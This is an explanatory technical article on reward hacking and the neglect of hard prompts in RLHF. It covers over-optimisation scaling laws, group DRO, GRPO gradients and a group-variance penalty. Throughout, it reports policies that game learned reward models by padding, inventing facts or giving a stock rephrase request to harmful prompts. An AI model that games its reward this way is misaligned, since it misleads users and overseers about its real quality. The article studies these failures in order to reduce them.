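# Group distributionally robust optimisation as a defence against reward hacking and neglect of hard prompts in RLHF

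## What are reward hacking, hard prompts and group robust training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a learned estimate of human preferences. People compare the model's responses, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. The language model is called the policy because it acts as a rule for producing responses to prompts.

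Reward hacking happens when the policy raises its score while the quality that the score is meant to measure stays the same or falls. Hard prompts are those on which the current policy earns low reward or seldom succeeds. Ordinary RLHF can neglect them because it maximises reward averaged over all prompts, and this average can rise without any improvement on the hard ones. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) connect the two problems in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*. They argue that reinforcement learning tends to focus on simple, high-reward data at the expense of challenging samples, and that with a flawed reward model this tendency can lead to reward hacking and meaningless text.

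Group robust methods sort the training data into groups, then either give more weight to the groups that do badly or penalise the gap between groups. The best-known method they build on is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which researchers developed largely on classification problems. A classifier's loss is calculated from known labels, but in RLHF a group's performance is usually measured with the reward model, which may itself be wrong.

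### The RLHF pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard RLHF method, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings, using 33,000 prompts. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The model being trained, called the policy, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored its answers. The Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm then made high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how much any one update could change the policy. Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting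 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers one response to another is then

$$P(y_{\text{good}} \succ y_{\text{bad}} \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_{\text{good}})}}{e^{r(x,\,y_{\text{good}})} + e^{r(x,\,y_{\text{bad}})}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{good}}) - r(x,y_{\text{bad}})\big),$$

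where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{good}}) - r(x,y_{\text{bad}}))$ over the human comparisons. If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the loss is 1.31.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every possible answer to one prompt leaves it unchanged. The comparisons therefore train the reward model to judge which of two poems is better, but not directly to judge whether a poem that scores 3 is better than a contract summary that scores 1. The network's shared parameters impose some relation between scores for different prompts, but that relation has not been checked against human judgements. This is harmless when training only compares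 answers to the same prompt, but becomes a weakness when a method compares rewards between groups of prompts.

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy does not maximise the reward model's score alone. As Zheng and colleagues write the standard objective (with $\lambda$ here for their coefficient), it maximises

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

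The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the supervised model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. To compute it, we take the log of the ratio of $\pi$'s probability for a response to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$'s, and average this over responses that $\pi$ produces. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The penalty preserves variety in the answers and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

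Early PPO implementations adjusted the KL penalty coefficient during training. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), most later ones keep it fixed. That study used 0.05, but lowered it to 0.0325 for 70-billion-parameter reward models, on the reasoning that a better reward model tolerates more optimisation. A fixed coefficient also penalises the policy at the same rate for departing from its starting point on prompts it has mastered and on prompts it keeps failing.

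### Proxy reward, true reward and over-optimisation

Measuring reward hacking requires both a proxy reward, which is the score from the learned reward model, and a true reward, which is the quality that people care about. Estimating the true reward precisely takes many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense with a synthetic design that researchers still use. They replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

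They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

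The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how quickly true reward rises at first, $\beta$ determines how strongly it later declines, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If, for illustration, $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, true reward would peak at a KL divergence of 4, and at 16 the responses would be no better than the starting model's. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at $n = 60{,}000$, so the fit was partly a prediction. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but over-optimised by almost the same amount.

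Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the proxy is their sum. Each unit of proxy gain then brings half a unit of true gain on average, so the true reward still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses outside the range that the reward model saw in training. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

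The results on the KL penalty give less support to standard practice. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in their PPO runs and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A policy held at a given divergence by a strong penalty had the same gold score as an unpenalised policy passing through that divergence. They called the effect "akin to early stopping". At a given divergence, the penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward with no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider. They warned that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. Their design also captures only the error between the proxy and gold models, not the error between the labels and what people actually want.

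### Later revisions of the over-optimisation result

Later work has mostly kept this pattern of rise and fall and refined the details. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) specify how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had left vague. They derive an attainable gain in true reward that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Moving the policy further therefore increases the attainable gain until $K$ is about $\log M$. Beyond that, the data can support no further gain, and the policy risks over-optimising.

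Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in peak gold reward, against 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the square root is not well established for that model, although the tests on larger proxies with noiseless labels favoured it. In either form, extra data brings small gains. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 per cent. The study used best-of-$n$ and reweighted samples and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, so it did not test Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty.

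Fresh labels help more than a fixed stock of them, but with diminishing returns. From their curve, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, should add $\beta d \log k$ to the true reward, so each extra round adds less. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model. Over-optimisation diminished as the reward models improved, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, does not avoid the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar degradation for DPO at high KL budgets.

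*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that reducing the penalty coefficient at each iteration worked better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically resetting the reference model worked better still. How the penalty is applied may therefore matter more than the early-stopping result suggests. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a policy confined to a smaller region is still maximising a wrong reward. It also notes that some recent large training runs on reasoning dropped the penalty. The objection about the wrong reward also applies to any method that redistributes effort between prompts without changing the reward.

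### Hard prompts and the average

Divide the training prompts into groups, let $p_g$ be the share of prompts in group $g$ and $J_g$ the policy's average reward there. The ordinary RLHF objective is then

$$J = \sum_g p_g J_g .$$

Each group of prompts affects the average reward in proportion to its size. In the data for the InstructGPT reward model, open-ended generation made up 45.6 per cent of prompts and extracting information from a text 1.9 per cent. With those shares, a gain of 0.1 in reward on generation would outweigh a loss of 2 on extraction. A large group can also stagnate if the policy produces nothing there to reinforce.

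Studies define hard prompts differently. In Zheng and colleagues' method, a classifier identifies the difficult group during training by looking for the split into two groups that makes their returns differ most. The method then subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance between the groups' average returns. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, use mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, where a check of the final answer replaces the reward model. They sample eight responses to each problem and sort problems into bins by how often at least one response has recently been correct. A low bin means that the policy is failing on those problems, whereas a low score from a reward model may mean either that the policy is answering badly or that the reward model gives lower scores to prompts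 of that kind.

### Training for the worst group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the form of group DRO that most later work adopts. The paper addresses spurious correlations, shortcuts that work for most training examples but fail on a minority. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a network can score well from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so mistakes on those images barely affect the average error.

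Ordinary training minimises average loss. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because the sum is linear in the weights, so its maximum puts everything on the worst group. An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs moves the weights gradually, alternating between a step on the weights and a step on the network. The weight step is

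$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}\, e^{\eta L_{h}}},$$

with $\eta$ as a step size. The network then takes an ordinary gradient step in which each example counts in proportion to the weight of its group.

If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, equal starting weights of 0.5, and $\eta = 1$, the exponentials are 1.22 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum of 3.94 gives new weights of about 0.31 and 0.69 (the starting weights cancel because they are equal). If the losses did not change, a second step would give 0.17 and 0.83. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step would give only 0.48 and 0.52. As the network improves on the worse group, that group's loss falls and its weight stops rising.

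The method did not work well without modification. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly, and once every training loss is close to zero, no group stands out as the worst and can be given more weight. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the networks from memorising the training data, either with a strong $\ell_2$ penalty on the size of the parameters or by ending training early. They ran the comparison on Waterbirds, on CelebA (hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare) and on MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" give a misleading cue). Test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent, was as follows.

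| Dataset | Regularisation | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

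Under standard settings, group DRO did no better than ordinary training on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds. With early stopping it gained 12 to 79 points, while average accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Regularisation alone did not help the rare groups, and on both image datasets it made ordinary training much worse for them, because a network that can no longer fit every example stops fitting those from the minority first.

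The simpler remedy of weighting groups by the inverse of their size came close to group DRO on the image data. On MultiNLI, however, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8 per cent, compared with 66.4 for ordinary training and 77.7 for group DRO. Rare groups are not always the difficult ones, and group DRO weights groups by their loss rather than their size.

To apply the method to RLHF, one replaces each group's loss with its negative reward, or with a training loss that depends on the reward. The new weights depend only on the difference between group losses, so an inconsistency in the reward model's scale can change them. If the policy answers two groups of prompts equally well but the reward model scores one group 0.8 lower, the weights move to 0.31 and 0.69 as before, and they keep moving for as long as the offset lasts. Strong regularisation does not fix this. In the experiments of Sagawa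 and colleagues, the labels defined success, and the danger was that good performance on training examples would not carry over to new ones, whereas a faulty reward model misjudges the training prompts as well.

### Two meanings of "group", and two methods named GRPO

"Group" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In group DRO, a group is a subset of the training data, such as a topic, a set of annotators or a difficulty level. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that has become common for reasoning models, a group is a set of responses to one prompt. Panaganti and colleagues, who combine the two techniques, sample four responses, or rollouts, per prompt during training. GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its set, which removes the need to train a separate network to predict expected reward. Because it doesn't compare rollouts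 across prompts, GRPO by itself does not protect topics or difficulty levels on which the model does badly.

The abbreviation GRPO is also ambiguous. It can stand for Group Robust Preference Optimization, which applies worst-group training to preference data, with subsets of that data as the groups. Below, GRPO always means Group Relative Policy Optimization.

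## Why does ordinary RLHF learn less from hard prompts, and how is this linked to reward hacking?

The mechanism is easiest to see with a pass-or-fail reward. Suppose each response to a prompt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the policy passes with probability $p$. Its expected reward on the prompt is then $p$. Training follows the gradient, which is the rate at which expected reward rises as the policy changes. To see how the gradient depends on difficulty, describe the policy by its log-odds of success, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Differentiating $p$ with respect to $z$ gives

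$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

At a success rate of $p = 0.5$, the gradient is 0.25. At $p = 0.02$ it is 0.0196, about thirteen times smaller, because only one rollout in fifty passes and the algorithm seldom has a success to reinforce. The gradient is also 0.0196 at $p = 0.98$, because there are few failures left to remove.

The difference accumulates over training. If each small step moves $z$ in proportion to the gradient, raising the success rate from 0.2 to 0.5 takes 6.5 units of time, and raising it from 0.02 to 0.5 takes 57. This calculation treats each prompt separately, but prompts share parameters in a real network, so the policy can also improve on a hard prompt by training on others.

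### What GRPO changes

GRPO gives each rollout in a set an advantage, a number that determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response. For a rollout with reward $r_j$,

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s + \varepsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the set, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a pass-or-fail reward and many rollouts, $s$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the earlier gradient by this leaves $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.14 at $p = 0.02$ and 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. The harder prompt is now at a disadvantage of less than four to one.

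Most of this improvement disappears when the sets are small. With four rollouts and a success rate of 0.02, all four fail 92 per cent of the time. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The next table gives the expected gradient on the log-odds, ignoring $\varepsilon$ and the clipping of large updates.

| Success rate | Without division by $s$ | GRPO, many rollouts | GRPO, four rollouts | Sets of four with both passes and failures |
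|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.14 | 0.034 | 8% |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 88% |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.14 | 0.034 | 8% |

With four rollouts, the gradient at 0.5 is again about twelve times the gradient at 0.02.

*DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares how several variants of GRPO weight prompts by their pass rate. DAPO drops prompts whose rollouts all pass or all fail, since these contribute nothing to the gradient. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and so returns to a weight of $p(1-p)$. Zhou and colleagues warn that concentrating on prompts of medium difficulty may make a model forget what it learned from simple ones. In GRPO runs on three models, they found that one pass rate always had a much larger loss than the others, and that the pattern changed with the model and the stage of training. But loss is only a rough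 guide to the gradient. In their approximation, it depends on the difference in length between correct and incorrect responses, so it could be zero while the policy was still learning.

With a pass-or-fail reward, a single prompt produces the largest gradient when the model succeeds half the time, and it produces equally little when it is nearly solved or nearly hopeless. The usual claim that reinforcement learning favours easy prompts is therefore not true of every easy prompt. Easy prompts can still dominate training when they are numerous, and Panaganti and colleagues argue that under uniform sampling the most frequent patterns, which are often the easier ones, do so.

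### When the reward is a score

A reward model gives graded scores, so there is no success rate to put into the formula. What matters instead is how much the scores vary between the responses that the policy is likely to give. In the pass-or-fail case this variance is exactly $p(1-p)$. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general bound. If $V(x)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$ and $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then

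$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,s(x)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the output and $\gamma(x)$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. When all the likely responses get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if that score is very poor. PPO has the same weakness. Optimisers that rescale the gradient of a whole batch do not cure it, because the prompt still contributes a negligible share of the batch.

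Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many prompts with almost no variation in reward and a low average reward. For two of them, NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and ToTTo (describing tables in a sentence), they correlated the initial standard deviation of a prompt's rewards with the later change in its average reward. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.46 under reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised fine-tuning on reference answers. Supervised fine-tuning could raise the average reward on prompts where reinforcement learning barely changed it.

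Failure to sample a good response could also explain this pattern, so they ran a second experiment without sampling, using classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels for an example, then rewarded a single label. When the model had not learned to give that label, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least in proportion to $1/s^2$, whereas supervised training needs time at most proportional to $\log(1/s)$. The $1/s^2$ rate agrees with the arithmetic for pass-or-fail rewards above.

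Neither raising the learning rate nor measures to make the outputs more varied helped on NarrativeQA. A preliminary round of supervised fine-tuning raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. A smaller round, with 1 per cent of the labelled inputs and 40 per cent of the optimisation steps, achieved 96 per cent of the reward from the full round. RLHF normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, so it should start with fewer of these stalled prompts than the experiments on raw pretrained models suggest. The study used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback, so it does not establish how common the problem is in RLHF.

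In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that when a model is trained on a learned reward, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The result holds for both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is. The variance here is between responses to the same prompt, not between groups as in the gap penalty.

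To test this, they used a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had, and trained five proxies on different mixtures of responses. They added a sixth reward model that ranked every pair as the gold model did but compressed the differences between scores. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each. The five proxies had reward variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and ranked 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own response pairs correctly. The perfectly accurate model had a variance of only 0.111, and it raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the gain in true reward. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate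 but to raise reward slowly, so they do not show that accuracy is generally harmful.

Early in training, some proxies raised the true reward faster than training directly on the gold model. With longer training, the true reward under a proxy levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. In a further experiment with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every starting policy and the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. A wide spread of scores makes the policy change quickly, whether or not the spread reflects real differences in quality.

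### From neglected prompts to reward hacking

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the gap penalty, link the neglect of hard prompts to reward hacking through the use of average reward. A gain in reward counts equally on any prompt, so training first improves the prompts where reward rises fastest. In their PPO runs, reward on the group they call simple rose quickly and fluctuated widely, while reward on the difficult group rose slowly and steadily. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their classifier chose the groups to make their returns as different as possible. We should therefore expect a gap in returns, though not the difference in steadiness.

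They also cite earlier work, including *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), for the claim that reinforcement learning neglects challenging samples. That study trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with PPO on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. The reward rose and the training loss converged, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found a matching improvement in the responses. The responses grew longer and more predictable, and the distribution of rewards developed a long tail. This is good evidence of over-optimisation, but the study did not divide the prompts by difficulty, so it cannot show that the policy neglected the hard ones or that the inflated scores came from the easy ones.

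Quick gains on easy prompts turn into reward hacking only if the reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. A pass-or-fail reward prevents this when the check is sound, because the gradient shrinks as the success rate approaches one. A reward model need not have such a ceiling. It may, for instance, keep rewarding extra length in answers that are already good. *Secrets of RLHF* similarly suggests that different data have different upper limits on reward, so the best policy appears before the collapse. If easy prompts reach their limit first, continued training on them exploits the reward model's errors while the average reward keeps rising. This is plausible, but a direct test would need to track true reward separately on easy and hard prompts, which neither study did.

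On this account, hacking and the neglect of hard prompts both arise because training favours quick gains, and the neglect does not itself cause hacking. Extra weight on hard prompts would therefore reduce hacking only by weakening optimisation on easy ones. According to Zheng and colleagues, giving every group equal weight in the average would not be enough to prevent hacking, because an inflated score in one group would still raise the average just as a real improvement would.

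Finally, they argue that practitioners set the KL penalty's single coefficient to control outliers, and that this also restrains the policy on hard prompts, where it needs more freedom to find better answers. They propose a coefficient that depends on the group. For example, suppose good responses to a prompt score $\Delta$ more than bad ones and the KL coefficient is $\lambda$. The policy that maximises the penalised reward then raises the log-odds of a good response by $\Delta/\lambda$ relative to the starting model. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the log-odds rise by 2, which raises a success rate of 0.5 to 0.88 but a success rate of 0.02 to only 0.13.

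*Secrets of RLHF* reports using $\lambda = 0.05$. With that value, the log-odds would rise by 20 and both prompts would end up almost always solved. The small gradient then limits learning on the hard prompt far more than the penalty does. The penalty matters again if the reward model barely separates good answers from bad ones. With $\Delta = 0.1$, the log-odds would again rise by only 2. A fixed coefficient therefore restricts learning most on prompts where the scores are close together, which are also the prompts where the gradient is small.

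### Three kinds of hard prompt

A prompt can be hard in three ways, which the argument so far has not distinguished. It may be rarely solved, meaning few rollouts pass a dependable check, such as whether the final answer is correct. It may be low-scored, meaning the reward model gives the policy's responses low scores. Or it may be unreliably scored, meaning the reward model often prefers the worse of two responses. A prompt can be hard in more than one way.

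Extra weight helps most clearly on rarely solved prompts, because each success that training reinforces is real. If every rollout fails, however, there is no gradient for reweighting to amplify. The benefit is less clear for prompts whose answers get low scores, which include the difficult group that Zheng and colleagues identify. If the reward model is underrating good answers, extra weight mostly trains the policy towards whatever small differences happen to raise the score.

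*Secrets of RLHF* gives examples of unreliable scoring from the test data for its own reward models. On a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai was, the reward model scored a longer response with made-up facts much higher than an accurate one. On a request for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, annotators preferred a reply requesting more information, but the reward model gave a higher score to a confident, inaccurate answer. In the English data, the two responses in a pair were often similar in quality, which made them harder for the reward model to tell apart. Overall accuracy was also not enough to judge whether a reward model was fit for training. After 200 training steps, the model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO runs that started from the 200-step version went badly.

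Errors like these can also increase the spread of scores on a prompt. A reward model that strongly favours confident invention gives the policy a large gradient towards it, so the policy may learn quickly on a prompt that is scored unreliably. Zheng and colleagues argue that hacking occurs on easy prompts, where real improvement runs out first. But some experiments find that hacking increases with difficulty, and in those cases the reward model may make more mistakes on hard prompts. If so, shifting training effort from easy prompts to hard ones exposes the policy to more of those mistakes.

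## How does a penalty on the gap between easy and hard groups work?

A gap penalty leaves the prompts alone and changes what the policy maximises. Zheng and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, presented theirs at the ICLR conference in 2024. Their policy maximises its average return minus a charge proportional to the variance of return between groups:

$$\max_\theta\; \bar R(\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_M(\theta)\big).$$

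In this formula, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\bar R$ is the average return over all the data, $R_g$ is the average return in group $g$, $M$ is the number of groups, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The return is the total reward that follows an action, and PPO treats each token of a response as an action. The classifier that infers the groups is trained to increase the variance, while the policy is trained to reduce it.

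### The origin of the penalty in invariant learning

The penalty comes from invariant learning, which trains a model on several groups of data and favours features that predict the answer equally well in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the best-known version, invariant risk minimisation, in 2019. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) describes it as learning a representation of the input that performs optimally within every group. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler condition, minimising the sum of the groups' losses plus a penalty on their variance. Zheng and colleagues apply the same variance term to returns.

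Coloured MNIST, a digit-recognition benchmark, illustrates the purpose of the penalty. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75 per cent of the time. Colour predicts the label 80 per cent of the time in one training group and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test data. Ordinary training learns to use colour. So does training for the worst group, because using colour gives an error rate of 20 per cent in the worse group, while using shape gives 25 per cent. The variance penalty favours shape because its error rate is the same in both groups.

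Krueger and colleagues reported a test accuracy of 68.7 per cent with the variance penalty, 22.3 per cent with group DRO and 17.1 per cent with ordinary training, where guessing would give 50. The penalty achieved this by lowering accuracy on the training data from 87.4 per cent to 71.5. However, some of these figures came from tuning on the test set. On the DomainBed benchmarks, where Krueger and colleagues chose their settings using only the training groups, the variance penalty scored 52.1 per cent on Coloured MNIST and ordinary training scored 52.0. The two were also within a point on three other datasets.

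Krueger and colleagues proved that equalising losses can lead a model to the true causes of the label. The proof assumes that the input contains those causes, that the groups differ through interventions on the input, and that the label is equally predictable for every input. RLHF prompts fail the last condition because some are much harder to answer well than others. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, thought that the penalty still lacked theoretical support and proposed a slight modification.

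Krueger and colleagues tried the variance penalty on simulated robots before Zheng and colleagues described their own method as the first, to their knowledge, to bring group invariant learning into reinforcement learning. Krueger and colleagues added misleading features to what the robots observed, and the penalty outperformed both ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation. The simulator set the reward in those tasks, so they did not test the penalty against errors in a learned reward.

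In RLHF, the penalty can act on a shortcut only if the shortcut earns more reward in one group than in another. In their conference slides, Zheng and colleagues describe a policy that hacked the reward by answering every harmful prompt with the same request to rephrase the question. If this stock reply scores well on one group of prompts and badly on the rest, it creates a gap between their returns, which the penalty counteracts. But if a reward model overrates long answers equally on every topic, padding raises every group's return by the same amount, so the variance doesn't change and the penalty has no effect.

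### How training infers the groups

Invariant learning normally starts from known groups, but Creager and colleagues devised a way to infer them. They train an ordinary classifier, freeze it, and search for the division of the training data on which it most violates the invariance condition. They then train a new model using the inferred groups. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, the search put most of the birds pictured on unusual backgrounds into the same group. Group DRO with the inferred groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7 per cent, compared with 60.3 for ordinary training and 84.6 for group DRO with the true groups.

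Zheng and colleagues merge the two stages because the responses keep changing as the policy learns, so fixed group labels would go out of date. Each iteration of their algorithm runs as follows.

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts. A prompt together with one sampled response forms a trajectory.
2. A classifier gives each trajectory a probability of belonging to each group. It sits on the last layer of the critic, the network that PPO trains to predict return, and the critic itself starts from the reward model's weights.
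3. The reward model scores the response, and the algorithm subtracts a KL penalty whose size depends on the classifier's output.
4. The algorithm calculates the average return of each group and the variance between these averages.
5. PPO updates the policy to raise the average return minus $\beta$ times the variance.
6. A further update trains the critic to predict return more accurately and the classifier to increase the variance.

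The assignment is soft, so a trajectory can count partly towards both groups. Write $G_i$ for the return of trajectory $\tau_i$ and $p(g \mid \tau_i)$ for the probability that it belongs to group $g$. Putting these probabilities in place of fixed labels gives

$$R_g = \frac{\sum_i p(g \mid \tau_i)\, G_i}{\sum_i p(g \mid \tau_i)}.$$

Suppose four trajectories have returns of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the classifier assigns each to the first group with probability 0.5, both groups average 2 and the variance is zero. If it gives the first two a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.1, the group averages become 3.2 and 0.8, and the variance rises to 1.44. Sorting trajectories by return therefore improves the classifier's objective, whatever the reason for the difference in returns.

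Creager and colleagues also tried alternating updates and found no benefit. They noted a conceptual difficulty with the method, which is that the model should be invariant across every division discovered during training, but each update uses only the latest one. In the RLHF version, a policy might narrow one gap, then lose that improvement when the classifier moves to a different split, and have to narrow the first gap again. The case for alternating is stronger in reinforcement learning because the policy generates new data at each step, which makes old labels less useful. But the policy would still have to adapt to a changing split.

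### How much weight the hard group receives

With two groups of equal size, the effect of the penalty reduces to a pair of weights. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Let $R_e$ and $R_h$ be the average returns of the easy and hard groups, and let $d = R_e - R_h$ be the gap. The variance of two numbers that differ by $d$ is $d^2/4$, so the objective is

$$J = \frac{R_e + R_h}{2} - \frac{\beta d^2}{4}.$$

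Differentiating with respect to each group's return gives the weight that the objective attaches to a small improvement there:

$$w_e = \frac{1 - \beta d}{2}, \qquad w_h = \frac{1 + \beta d}{2}.$$

The weights always sum to one. A larger gap moves weight to the hard group, and the weights return to one half each as the gap closes.

| Objective | Gap $d$ | Weight on easy group | Weight on hard group |
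|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | any | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Gap penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gap penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 100 | 0 | 1 |
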